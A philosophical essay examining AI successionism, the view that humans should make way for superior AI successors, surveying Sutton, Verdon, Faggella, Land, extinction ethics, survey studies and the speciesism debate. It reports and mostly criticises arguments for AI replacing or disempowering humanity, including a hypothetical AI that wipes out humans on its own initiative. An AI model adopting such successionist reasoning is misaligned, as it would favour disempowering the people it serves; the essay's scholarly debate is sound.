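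Intelligence makes a being better at getting what it wants, but that doesn't always make the world better. A clever forger is more capable than a clumsy one, but the extra skill doesn't improve the world. An argument that more capable successors would be better than humans therefore also needs an account of what makes a successor valuable. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* identifies David A. Price as the *Wall Street Journal* essayist who asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That may be true, but it doesn't address people's usual objections to being killed, which aren't about DNA.

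Verdon answers that the winners will be conscious. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, nobody needs to worry about "zombies", highly intelligent systems that feel nothing, because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. The notes describe consciousness as a stage that any intelligence reaches once it is large and well organised enough, but give no evidence for this. Chess programs beat every human player and presumably feel nothing. If experience takes energy and adds nothing to performance, competition might even remove it. Without evidence that the winners would be conscious, Verdon's view is close to the claim that whoever wins deserves to win.

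Daniel Faggella takes a different view. He is an entrepreneur who hosts The Trajectory, an interview series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. He defines a *worthy successor* as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In particular, it must be conscious and have *autopoiesis* (literally "self-making"), which he uses to mean that it keeps developing new abilities and new kinds of experience. A mindless machine that covered the planet in factories would not qualify, however completely it had outcompeted its rivals. The topics that the journalist Robert Wright (2026) lists for his January 2026 conversation with Faggella include succession scenarios to avoid.

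His idea has attracted interest. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that about 100 people, including AI researchers and philosophers, attended his "Worthy Successor" symposium in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. A symposium in New York followed in September 2025.

Faggella's conditional claim is much harder to dismiss than the claim that winners deserve to win, because he has already accounted for the main objection. But the two traits don't guarantee that a successor is good. A conscious tyrant who kept inventing new abilities and pleasures for himself would have both, so moral value has to be a further requirement. The claim is also about who should be in charge, so by itself it would support disempowering humans at most. A worthy successor might well choose to look after the humans it had relieved of power. Someone can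 also accept Faggella's whole definition and still think that nobody is close to building such a successor.

Faggella thinks *potentia* should expand. He takes the word from the philosopher Spinoza and uses it for the powers by which living things persist and grow. *Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, objects that attempts to name one ultimate value tend to go wrong at the extreme. If the value is complexity, one common measure of it is highest for random noise. If it is entropy, the best universe would be a thin, dispersed gas, and if it is the opposite of entropy, the best universe would be frozen and motionless. The essay treats "potentia" as a way to avoid this problem by inventing a word too vague to have an extreme.

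The essay compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. A commenter called this unfair, because an improved forest would have giant redwoods, peaches, fireflies and no mosquitoes. That forest does sound better, but people can tell only because they already know what they like about forests. They would have to judge a successor in the same way, because its position at the end of a trend wouldn't show whether it was better.

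### From what happens to what should happen

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how they got there. An argument that humans should give way to AI because evolution is heading in that direction does the same thing unless it includes a claim about value. With such a claim the argument can be valid, but its conclusion then rests mainly on that claim and not on evolution. For example, someone who thinks people should create as much happiness as possible has a reason to build happy machines whether or not evolution is heading toward them.

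A comment under Verdon's notes illustrates the point with a doctor who could cure a woman's cancer but declines because, he says, it is the will of the universe for the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. He lectures her on nitrogen, and everything he says about it may be correct, but it doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

Verdon could answer that humans exist only because earlier species gave way. The notes argue that if every ancestor had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree, human civilisation would never have appeared. People can be glad that earlier species gave way without being obliged to give way to whatever comes next. Humans also exist because an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, but that does not give them a reason to welcome another one.

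Julian Huxley's grandfather, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, had already rejected this way of thinking in an 1893 lecture. He concluded that moral progress depended on fighting evolution, for example by caring for people whom natural selection would have killed.

The English philosopher Nick Land, who founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick with Sadie Plant in the 1990s, sees capitalism as a process that uses people to build an artificial superintelligence and then has no more use for them. He hardly tries to show that this succession would be good for anyone. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes his 1994 line that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Verdon, in his notes, credits Land with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Blaze Media quotes a 2017 essay in which Land saw no difference between destroying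 capitalism and intensifying it.

The philosopher Vincent Lê, who wrote a book on Land, discusses him in *The no-human future* (2026). In a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today, Lê says that Land finds this prospect joyous. Land is committed to knowing reality as it is, without interference from human beliefs and wishes. In Land's view, people can contribute only by staying out of the way. Lê also distinguishes him from the white supremacists who call themselves accelerationists, since Land has no interest in preserving any human population.

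Land is more consistent than successionists who promise that the machines will be our children, but his consistency makes it hard for him to persuade anyone. If human values don't matter, he can't appeal to them, so he gives people who don't share his passion for inhuman knowledge no reason to step aside. Even those who share it might want to stay alive to gain some of that knowledge themselves. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) takes Land's challenge to humanism seriously but draws the opposite lesson, that people need a new moral outlook that preserves their agency. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) likewise calls for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win.

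### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why people come to believe in succession, leaving aside whether it is true. He thinks AI makes people uncomfortable in several ways. Many of those who build it know the arguments that it could be disastrous but want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad about becoming obsolete or frightened of extinction. Most would like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from a few centuries of success that technology usually makes life better.

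Successionism relieves all of this discomfort at once. The engineer can believe that she is a hero, that she is on the right side of history, and that the future will be wonderful even if she isn't in it. Kulveit compares the spread of such beliefs to evolution, because people keep recombining old ideas and the combinations that ease the discomfort catch on. These ideas include disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism, the image of AIs as children, and faith in progress. He expects the pressure toward such beliefs to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as more powerful AI approaches.

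This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no systematic evidence for it, and it would be hard to test. If successionism turned out to be unusually common among AI researchers, that might be because they need the comfort, or because they know more about what AI can become.

Even if Kulveit is right about why people believe in successionism, the belief could still be true. A frightened patient may believe in a new drug because she wants to get well, but trials show whether it works. Opponents of succession have motives too. As humans, they have an obvious interest in believing that humans should stay in charge, and some may enjoy knowing a terrible secret about the end of the world. If a comforting cause made a belief false, it would be false that humanity should step aside and also false that it shouldn't, which is impossible. Kulveit avoids this mistake. He considers successionism false and dangerous,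 but he gives his reasons in an appendix, separate from his account of why it spreads.

His account does affect how much weight to give other people's opinions. The fact that someone holds a belief is evidence for it only to the extent that

P(she believes it, if it is true) > P(she believes it, if it is false).

If engineers would find successionism attractive whether or not it is true, they are about as likely to believe it if it is false as if it is true, so the number who believe it is little evidence for it. Sutton's Turing Award is a good reason to listen to him about how machines learn, but his views on whether people should make way for those machines should be judged on his reasons alone.

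## What would be lost if humans ended and their successors flourished?

Suppose machines replace humanity and flourish. They are conscious, enjoy their lives, and preserve human knowledge and culture. Philosophers disagree about whether this outcome would be bad, partly because they disagree about what makes human extinction bad.

### Three views of extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process by which the species ends, from *Being Extinct*, the condition that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. A person may fear a painful death without minding that she will no longer exist, or she may mind both.

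Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early. On an *equivalence view*, nothing else about it can be bad. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humans afterwards is bad as well. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, that absence would be better than humanity carrying on. As a simplification, we can write

badness of extinction = D + L,

where D covers the suffering and early deaths, and L is whatever the absence of humans adds. L is zero on an equivalence view, positive on a further-loss view and negative on a pro-extinctionist one. If successors preserve a share k of whatever L measures, the badness becomes

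D + (1 − k)L.

The three views lead to different judgments of a violent replacement, in which machines kill everyone within a week, and a peaceful one, in which the last generation freely chooses not to have children and machines look after it.

| View | Peaceful replacement | Violent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if the last people live well | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths |
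| Further-loss | Bad, unless the successors keep what matters | Terrible, and worse still if they don't keep it |
| Pro-extinctionist | Possibly good, depending on the successors | Terrible while it happens, possibly better afterwards |

Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks a violent end would be almost unimaginably bad. Eight billion people would die, and those who knew what was happening could not comfort one another with the thought that humanity would go on. Even a peaceful end could be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with nobody to run the hospitals. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks it is always a harm to come into existence, allows that creating a few more people might be justified to spare the last ones misery. Machines that could care for the last generation would remove that problem. On an equivalence view, whether those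 machines went on to flourish would make no difference to how bad the end of humanity had been.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a further-loss view. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everybody refused to have children. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so for him the loss would consist of happiness. Happy machines could make up for it. If their lives were better than human ones, as Shiller expects, they would more than make up for it, and k would be greater than 1. Whether a further-loss view opposes replacement therefore depends on what the loss is supposed to be.

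Pro-extinctionists might object to the successors more than to the end of humanity. Arthur Schopenhauer, the German pessimist, thought that living beings alternate endlessly between need and boredom, and that it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Someone who agrees with him would see no benefit in the end of humanity if conscious machines started the same cycle again. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which rejects killing, asks people to stop having children for the sake of the rest of nature. Its members would be unlikely to welcome successors who replaced forests with data centres.

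### Humanity as something worth keeping

Some philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to include successors. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life originating on Earth, and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By these definitions, machines that killed every living person might have committed genocide without causing human extinction. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must be prevented even if one of them is working to replace the species. But a definition can't show that nothing was lost, because that depends on what was worth keeping.

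Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions will die even if humanity survives, many horribly and before their time. The main difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers two explanations of why this matters. One is that people have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value, and the right response to something with final value is to sustain it.

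Johann Frick explains why extinction would be bad without implying that anyone should have more children. Someone who loves tigers wants there to be tigers in a hundred years, but she needn't want as many as possible. Similarly, a small human population that lasted would satisfy Frick's reason for preserving humanity about as well as a huge one.

It is less clear whether artificial heirs would satisfy it. Frick connects humanity's value with capacities such as language, moral reasoning and the ability to make and enjoy art. Heirs with the same capacities might be just as valuable, but it wouldn't follow that *humanity* had survived. *‘Humanity’* suggests that people think of humanity less as the set of all living humans than as "some corporate entity" independent of its parts. A choir, for example, can last for five centuries while its singers change. If robots joined one at a time and learned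 the music from the older singers, it might still be the same choir when the last human left. If a company opened a robot choir across the street and the old one closed, the old choir would be gone, even if the robots sang just as well.

On this view, artificial heirs could carry humanity on only if they grew up within human society. Having a copy of the world's libraries would not be enough. Someone could still object that a choir of robots is no longer a human choir. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick ends by asking what the survival of humanity means, without giving a positive answer.

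Frick also discusses a problem for the *intuition of neutrality*, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objects that neutral additions would be "greedy", because they could cancel out real losses. Suppose Bob's welfare is 60, and adding Ann would be neutral whether her welfare was 50 or 60. Adding Ann at 60 while lowering Bob to 59 is better than adding her at 50 and leaving Bob at 60, since the same two people exist either way and Ann gains far more than Bob loses. If the first option were worse than never adding Ann, adding her at 50 would be worse too, which contradicts the assumption that it was neutral. So the first option can't be worse than never adding Ann, even though it lowers Bob's welfare and adding her was supposed to be neutral.

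In the same way, the existence of billions of artificial heirs might make it hard for anyone who accepted the intuition to say that replacing humanity had made the world worse. Frick's argument seems to avoid this problem because it is about how to treat something valuable and doesn't require ranking whole worlds. A curator has a reason not to let a painting rot, even if nobody can say whether the world would be better with the painting or with something else in its place.

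### Keeping what already exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2012), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people should be inclined to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something more valuable. Someone who would give up a thing as soon as something slightly better came along values only the amount of value it contains, not the thing itself. Cohen wrote about works of art and his own college, but Mogensen cites him alongside Frick for the view that humanity itself is worth conserving.

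People could refuse to give way to machines while admitting that the machines would be wiser and happier. Similarly, if an architect offered to replace a village's plain stone church with a more beautiful one, the villagers could refuse without claiming that theirs was the better building. They might value it as the particular church it is, or because they were married in it.

Cohen isn't making the mistake that Bostrom and Ord call status quo bias, though his view resembles it. A person with that bias believes the present state is best because she is used to it. Cohen says that wanting to keep something is part of valuing it, and he never says that the present state is best. He could consistently say the same in a world that had always belonged to machines, where he would oppose replacing them with slightly better humans.

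Artificial heirs could not fully satisfy Cohen, however faithfully they looked after human culture, because human beings are also an existing valuable thing, and they would be gone. But he did not think people should keep what they have no matter how much better the alternative is. His argument would count heavily against replacement if the heirs' lives were only a little better than human ones, but it might not be enough if they were a thousand times better. Cohen's reasoning would also protect machines once they existed. If humans and conscious machines had lived together for a century, it would count against getting rid of either.

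### Projects that need a future

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, asks how the prospect of humanity's end would affect people who are still alive. In his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that you will live out your natural life but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In another case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that many people would lose heart in both cases. A scientist working on a cancer cure that is decades away would have little reason to continue, and even music and literature might mean less to people.

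*Death and the Afterlife*, in Boston Review, concludes that in one specific sense people's own survival matters less to them than the survival of the human race. It doesn't deny that people are terrified of dying, but argues that they can go on caring about other things when they know they will die, and might find this much harder if they knew that humanity was about to disappear.

The critic Adam Kirsch makes a stronger claim, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*. If people knew that the species would end in fifty years, he writes, "all the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd". That goes too far. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in a comment printed with Scheffler's book, argued that much of what people enjoy, such as music and friendship, doesn't depend on anyone coming later. A nurse who relieves a dying man's pain has also done something worthwhile,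 even if the species will soon end.

Some human projects would still be worthwhile if artificial successors replaced humans, but others would not. A physicist working towards a complete theory of the universe might be content for a machine to finish it. A composer might be content if her successors could hear music as well as store it. But a cancer researcher would be working on a disease that her successors could not get, and a couple restoring a farm for their grandchildren would have nobody to leave it to.

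Günther Anders thought that human extinction would make everyone who had ever lived die a "second death", because nobody would remember them. Successors who knew and cared about human history would prevent this, but stored biographies with nobody to read them presumably would not.

In a later book, which Torres quotes, Scheffler adds that people who value something want it to last, and that extinction shocks them partly because so much would disappear, including graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. Successors could learn the dances, but much human humour is about having a body, and beings who had never been hungry, drunk or embarrassed might preserve the jokes without finding them funny.

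The loss of heart that Scheffler predicts would affect people living before extinction, so even someone with an equivalence view can count it as part of D. But it depends on people's attitudes. Hans Moravec, who thought of machines as humanity's children, might die happy knowing that they would carry on, so replacement would cause him little of the loss Scheffler describes. Scheffler's argument gives people who don't see machines as their heirs a strong reason to resist replacement, but it can't show that they would be wrong to change their minds.

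### Does it matter when humanity ends?

In "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), the British philosopher James Lenman denies that early extinction is worse in itself than late extinction. Humans will die out eventually, and there will be a last generation whenever this happens, so delay only postpones whatever that generation suffers. If it doesn't matter how many people ever live, it is hard to say, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, why ten thousand more generations would be better than ten.

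Lenman disputes the objection that humanity has unfinished business, such as world peace or a complete science, and that ending now would be like closing a novel halfway through. He argues that human history has no natural shape of this kind. A novel has a middle because someone planned its ending, but nobody planned one for humanity, so it is unclear what would count as stopping too soon.

The obvious reply to Lenman is that it does matter how many people live, but this doesn't help someone who wants humans in particular to continue. According to Torres, the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people would live if humans survived for another ten million years, with a steady population and lives of a hundred years. If each happy life makes the world better, early extinction would be an enormous loss. But happy machines would also make the world better, and there might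 be more of them.

Frick and Cohen offer a different answer. People who value a cathedral want it to stand for another five hundred years, though they know it will crumble one day. They are responding to something in front of them, not judging the whole of time from outside, and the same is true of people who want humanity to last. Lenman could accept much of this, because he allows that, from the point of view of their own generation, people have good reasons to care about survival. He only denies that those reasons remain once someone gives up that point of view.

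The philosopher Toby Handfield reaches a similar conclusion in a paper on how the species should end. He argues that the main reasons to prolong it are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these will eventually favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between duties to their own people and a duty to let humanity die out.

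Superior machines might create a conflict between impartial judgment and personal attachments. A woman of 30 who wanted children could accept that, from an impartial standpoint, the machines would make better use of the land, and still have strong personal reasons to want a human future. People disagree about how much weight such attachments deserve when they favour one's own species.

### Successors as a last resort

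Lavazza and Vilaça think humanity should survive if it can, but they propose artificial successors in case it can't. In their scenario, climate change or a series of incurable viruses gradually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Before humans die out, they build humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular individuals by observing them and absorbing their memories as stories, pictures and sounds. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants the robot Klara to replace her sick daughter if the girl dies.

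Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça assume that these robots would probably not be conscious. They admit that only part of the value of the human world would survive, but think this is better than losing all of it. The robots could continue to pursue knowledge. They could also behave in ways that people would call moral, as Klara does when she gives up a component she needs, hoping to help Josie. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore suggest that the robots would have a new, intermediate kind of value, more than instrumental but less than the value of sentient beings.

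It is hard to see what this intermediate value would consist of. Klara's sacrifice is moving because Josie could get well. If nothing can be good or bad for any robot, a robot that gives up a part for another robot benefits no one.

Lavazza and Vilaça's better argument for building the robots is that the machines might restart life from simple chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like humans. An unconscious robot would then be useful like a seed bank, and the attempt would be well worth making if it had any real chance of success.

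They also consider how to choose the successors' traits and which people to copy. Selecting only kind and submissive robots might not produce a good society, and people from different cultures would never agree on the right mixture. They therefore propose leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm that experts have trained to be as neutral as possible, which people could vote to rely on. But someone has to decide which examples are good ones for the algorithm to learn from, so people would disagree again when the experts chose the training data.

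Their proposal does not support replacing humanity when extinction is avoidable. If humans are bound to die out, successors who preserve a share k of what matters reduce the loss from L to (1 − k)L, so even a small k helps. If humans could survive, there would be no loss without replacement, so choosing it causes a loss of (1 − k)L.

They also discuss an AI that wipes out humanity on its own initiative. Since humans would have created and educated it, they say, it might be a "super-successor" that preserved much of what people had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and had both good and bad descendants. But Cain's good descendants did not make the murder less wrong, and an AI's achievements would do nothing for the people it had killed.

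### What people think about extinction

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the second difference was much greater, because only killing everyone would destroy the whole future.

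Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. If only deaths mattered, the first difference would be four times as great, since it involves the deaths of 80 percent of the population and the second involves another 20 percent. The researchers classified people who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

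Other participants read versions in which the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, or made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version included a reminder to think about long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would eventually have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, unless everyone died. The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

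| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people believe. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the victims and neglected the long term, and that their answers may not reflect their considered views. As support, they found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This finding is suggestive, but people can do well on such a test and still be wrong about ethics.

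The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who read the basic version. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins.

The version about sterility is the closest to a peaceful replacement because it ends the species without killing anyone, although the sterility was forced on people and no machines took over. About half of the British participants and 29 percent of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad in this version. The American result was not clearly different from the result for the version in which people die.

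The version with a wonderful future is harder to interpret. In it, participants read that if everyone dies, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". They may have minded losing the happy future, the culture or the human species. Flourishing successors could have a happy future and preserve human culture after humans died out, so the experiment can't show how people would judge that outcome.

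Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report surveys from 2022 to 2024 that asked two groups of Americans and one group in China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In each group, between 66 and 70 percent said bad, between 6 and 9 percent said good, and the rest, about a quarter, said neither. The surveys had only 579 participants in total, recruited from online panels, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion in either country.

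When asked further questions, most participants said they had imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. On average, they still considered painless extinction bad, which suggests that many of them don't hold an equivalence view. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly was that all human progress would be lost. Coleman and colleagues did not ask about replacement by AI, and people who gave that reason might feel differently if machines built on that progress.

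Surveys like these can correct philosophers who assume everybody shares their intuitions. They also bear directly on Scheffler's prediction that people would lose heart, since it is a claim about how people would react. But they can't settle whether extinction is bad, because most people can be wrong about a moral question, as they were in many societies that accepted slavery. And if a four-sentence reminder can double the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad, their first answers are weak evidence of what they would think after a year of reflection.

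A survey about replacement could add two outcomes to those Schubert and colleagues used. In both, the last human generation would freely choose not to have children, and machines would preserve human knowledge. The machines would be conscious and happy in one outcome but feel nothing in the other. Comparing the answers would help to show whether people care most about happiness, culture, or the continued existence of humans.

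## Is preferring humans to other minds a prejudice?

Wanting humans in particular to continue, however good their successors would be, may seem like favouritism. During an argument about the dangers of AI at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* relays a New York Times report that the argument ended their friendship.

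Musk told the story again in April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of this insult, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), though his testimony gives only his side of the quarrel. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) says the insult meant that Musk cares more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. Many people would readily admit to that, which raises the question of why anyone considers it an accusation.

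### Equal interests

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer looks back on that book and writes that people commonly ignore or discount the interests of sentient animals merely because the animals aren't human. He considers this bias similar in important respects to the biases behind racism and sexism.

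Singer's alternative is *equal consideration of interests*, the principle that a difference of species, like a difference of race, does not by itself justify giving equal interests unequal weight. Suppose a man counts a horse's pain at one-tenth of a human's. He would let nine horses suffer to spare one person the same pain, and Singer would ask him what about horses makes their pain matter so much less.

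The principle doesn't require people to treat every being alike. A slap that a horse barely notices would hurt a baby badly, so slapping the baby is worse.

In this form, the charge applies to Musk only if digital beings would have interests and he would discount those interests because the beings aren't human. Someone who prefers humans because he thinks machines feel nothing isn't a speciesist, even if he is wrong about machines.

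### More important to us

The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered Singer in a lecture that was published after his death as *The Human Prejudice*. The Daily Princetonian reported on the lecture in *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002).

Williams begins with the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the universe, usually a high one because God takes a special interest in them. He thinks this belief is dead or dying. But people who feel that humans are insignificant specks make the same mistake, because they too imagine that the universe has a scale of importance. If there is no such scale, people who favour humans needn't be claiming that humans rank high on it. They may mean only that human beings are "more important to us", which is unsurprising, since they are human themselves. The same reasoning counts against Verdon's appeal to the will of the universe.

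A racist could also say that white people are more important to him. Williams replies that racists have rarely stopped at that claim. When asked for a justification, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans seldom offer any further justification. If they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help without first asking what those people are like.

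Williams admits that the preference may still be a prejudice, just a very deep one. So he asks what Singer would replace it with. To explain why killing a person is usually more serious than killing an animal, Singer points to qualities such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams replies that if these qualities matter because people value them, people value humanity too. If they matter because the universe is simply better for containing them, he says, Singer's argument again depends on a cosmic scale of value.

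This is a good challenge to arguments based on rationality but a weaker one to arguments based on suffering, because pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not it has any cosmic importance.

Williams has a separate argument about suffering. Utilitarians sometimes ask what an impartial observer would choose if he took on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that taking on all that suffering for even a few seconds would be unendurable, and that anyone who let it guide them would annihilate the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu, both quoted in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), object that the observer would take on everyone's happiness too. Grau, who defends Williams, doubts that happiness would be much comfort to someone in such torment. But people can give suffering equal weight without feeling it all. A doctor deciding which of forty casualties to treat first doesn't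 need to feel their pain, and she would probably decide worse if she did.

### The kindest possible managers

Williams then imagines aliens arriving on Earth. If they want to kill everyone, he finds the case easy, because people may defend themselves. In his harder case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable, and much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they would painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity".

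Williams compares the resisters to those members of a people such as the Basques who don't want a larger nation to absorb them. They appeal to loyalty, and even those who reject the appeal understand it. He argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea people already have, and that they rely on it whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

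Finally, Williams supposes that the aliens decide that human prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who accepts only principles that every rational being could share might have to agree with them, and she couldn't be sure that any reluctance she felt wasn't another prejudice. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

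The example shows that loyalty to one's species makes sense, but not that it is good, since loyalty among gangsters makes sense too. Williams knows this and mentions the lies and violence that often accompany loyalty to a group. He also notices that people tend to approve of such loyalty in weak groups and oppose it in dominant ones. This matters for AI because humans could end up in either position. The slogan "Stand up for human beings" would be inspiring if powerful machines were taking over, but ugly if it came from a company that owned a million suffering digital minds.

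Williams's defence also fits animals better than it fits AI. He thinks that favouring humans over animals differs from racism partly because animals can't argue back, so the only question is how people should treat them. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how to treat them would already be prejudiced. If a machine could ask for a justification and understand the answer, this difference would disappear. Williams himself wrote that anyone who met aliens and wondered only how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

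### What people would owe the gods

Savulescu replied to Williams in an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" The gods are posthumans and radically enhanced people, and he argues that ordinary humans would have duties to them. Savulescu is a *personist*, meaning he thinks that what matters is having the capacities of a person, such as consciousness and rationality. Grau quotes him as saying that belonging to a species is only a matter of who can interbreed with whom, or of having a certain set of chromosomes, and that neither has moral significance.

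To support this, Savulescu supposes that half the human population turns out to be made of silicon instead of carbon, and that nobody had noticed. Most people probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species doesn't really matter to them. Grau replies that people would go on thinking of their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics. He adds the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that people don't eat their dead, although the dead are neither conscious nor rational. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

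Grau is probably right that people care about being human in this everyday sense, but that sense may not exclude machines. If people would accept silicon neighbours they had known for years, they might also come to accept artificial minds that had grown up among them.

Savulescu's position will trouble many readers more than speciesism does. He thinks moral status comes in degrees and accepts that smarter people have more of a right to live. Personists can disagree and hold, as Buchanan does, that all persons have equal status. Savulescu also writes that people might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

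He still thinks humans could be justified in resisting superior beings who tried to kill them, but on grounds of self-interest. A soldier may likewise have good reason to desert even when morality requires him to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be *morally* right. Self-interest would also give a 90-year-old woman little reason to resist if she expected to die before the superior beings reached her town, even if she cared about what happened to the people there afterwards.

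Singer answers Williams's question more directly. In a reply Grau quotes, he says, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded, well-informed judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks people should overcome their tribal instincts and accept it.

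A resister could give the same answer, because she thinks it is sometimes right to stand by one's own. This is where she and Singer disagree. She would also have good reason to doubt the aliens' verdict. People have often claimed that the world would be better without some group, and such claims have a terrible record. Even a utilitarian should suspect a mistake when someone says this about all of humanity.

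### Those who could have been persons

Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, long found Singer's charge compelling and then began to doubt it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) argues that most people accept a view he calls *modal personism* rather than speciesism ("modal" refers to what is possible). He defines a person as an individual who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and a *modal person* as someone who isn't a person but could have been one. On this view, a person's interests count for more than the same interests in other beings, and a modal person's interests count for more than those of an animal with similar mental capacities.

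A man whose brain was badly injured in infancy may have roughly the mental capacities of a dog. He would have been a person if his early life had gone differently, but nothing in the dog's normal development could have made it one. So Kagan can say that the man's suffering matters more than the dog's without claiming that species matters in itself.

This would justify much of people's preference for humans over animals, but it would not justify preferring humans to Page's digital life forms if those were self-conscious and rational, because they would then be persons too.

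Kagan isn't confident that his view is defensible. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, points out that Kagan's definition covers only beings who have lost the chance to become persons, so it leaves out healthy newborns, who still have that chance. An infant born without most of its brain would then seem to have a higher status than a healthy one, at least if their mental capacities were equally developed, and nobody can believe that. If Kagan included potential persons, a foetus shortly before birth might count for more than the injured man, since it is closer to being a person. A dog might also qualify if scientists learned to insert genes that made its brain grow over several years until it could reason. Software would make the problem worse, because almost any program might become a person after enough upgrades, at least if it would still be the same program.

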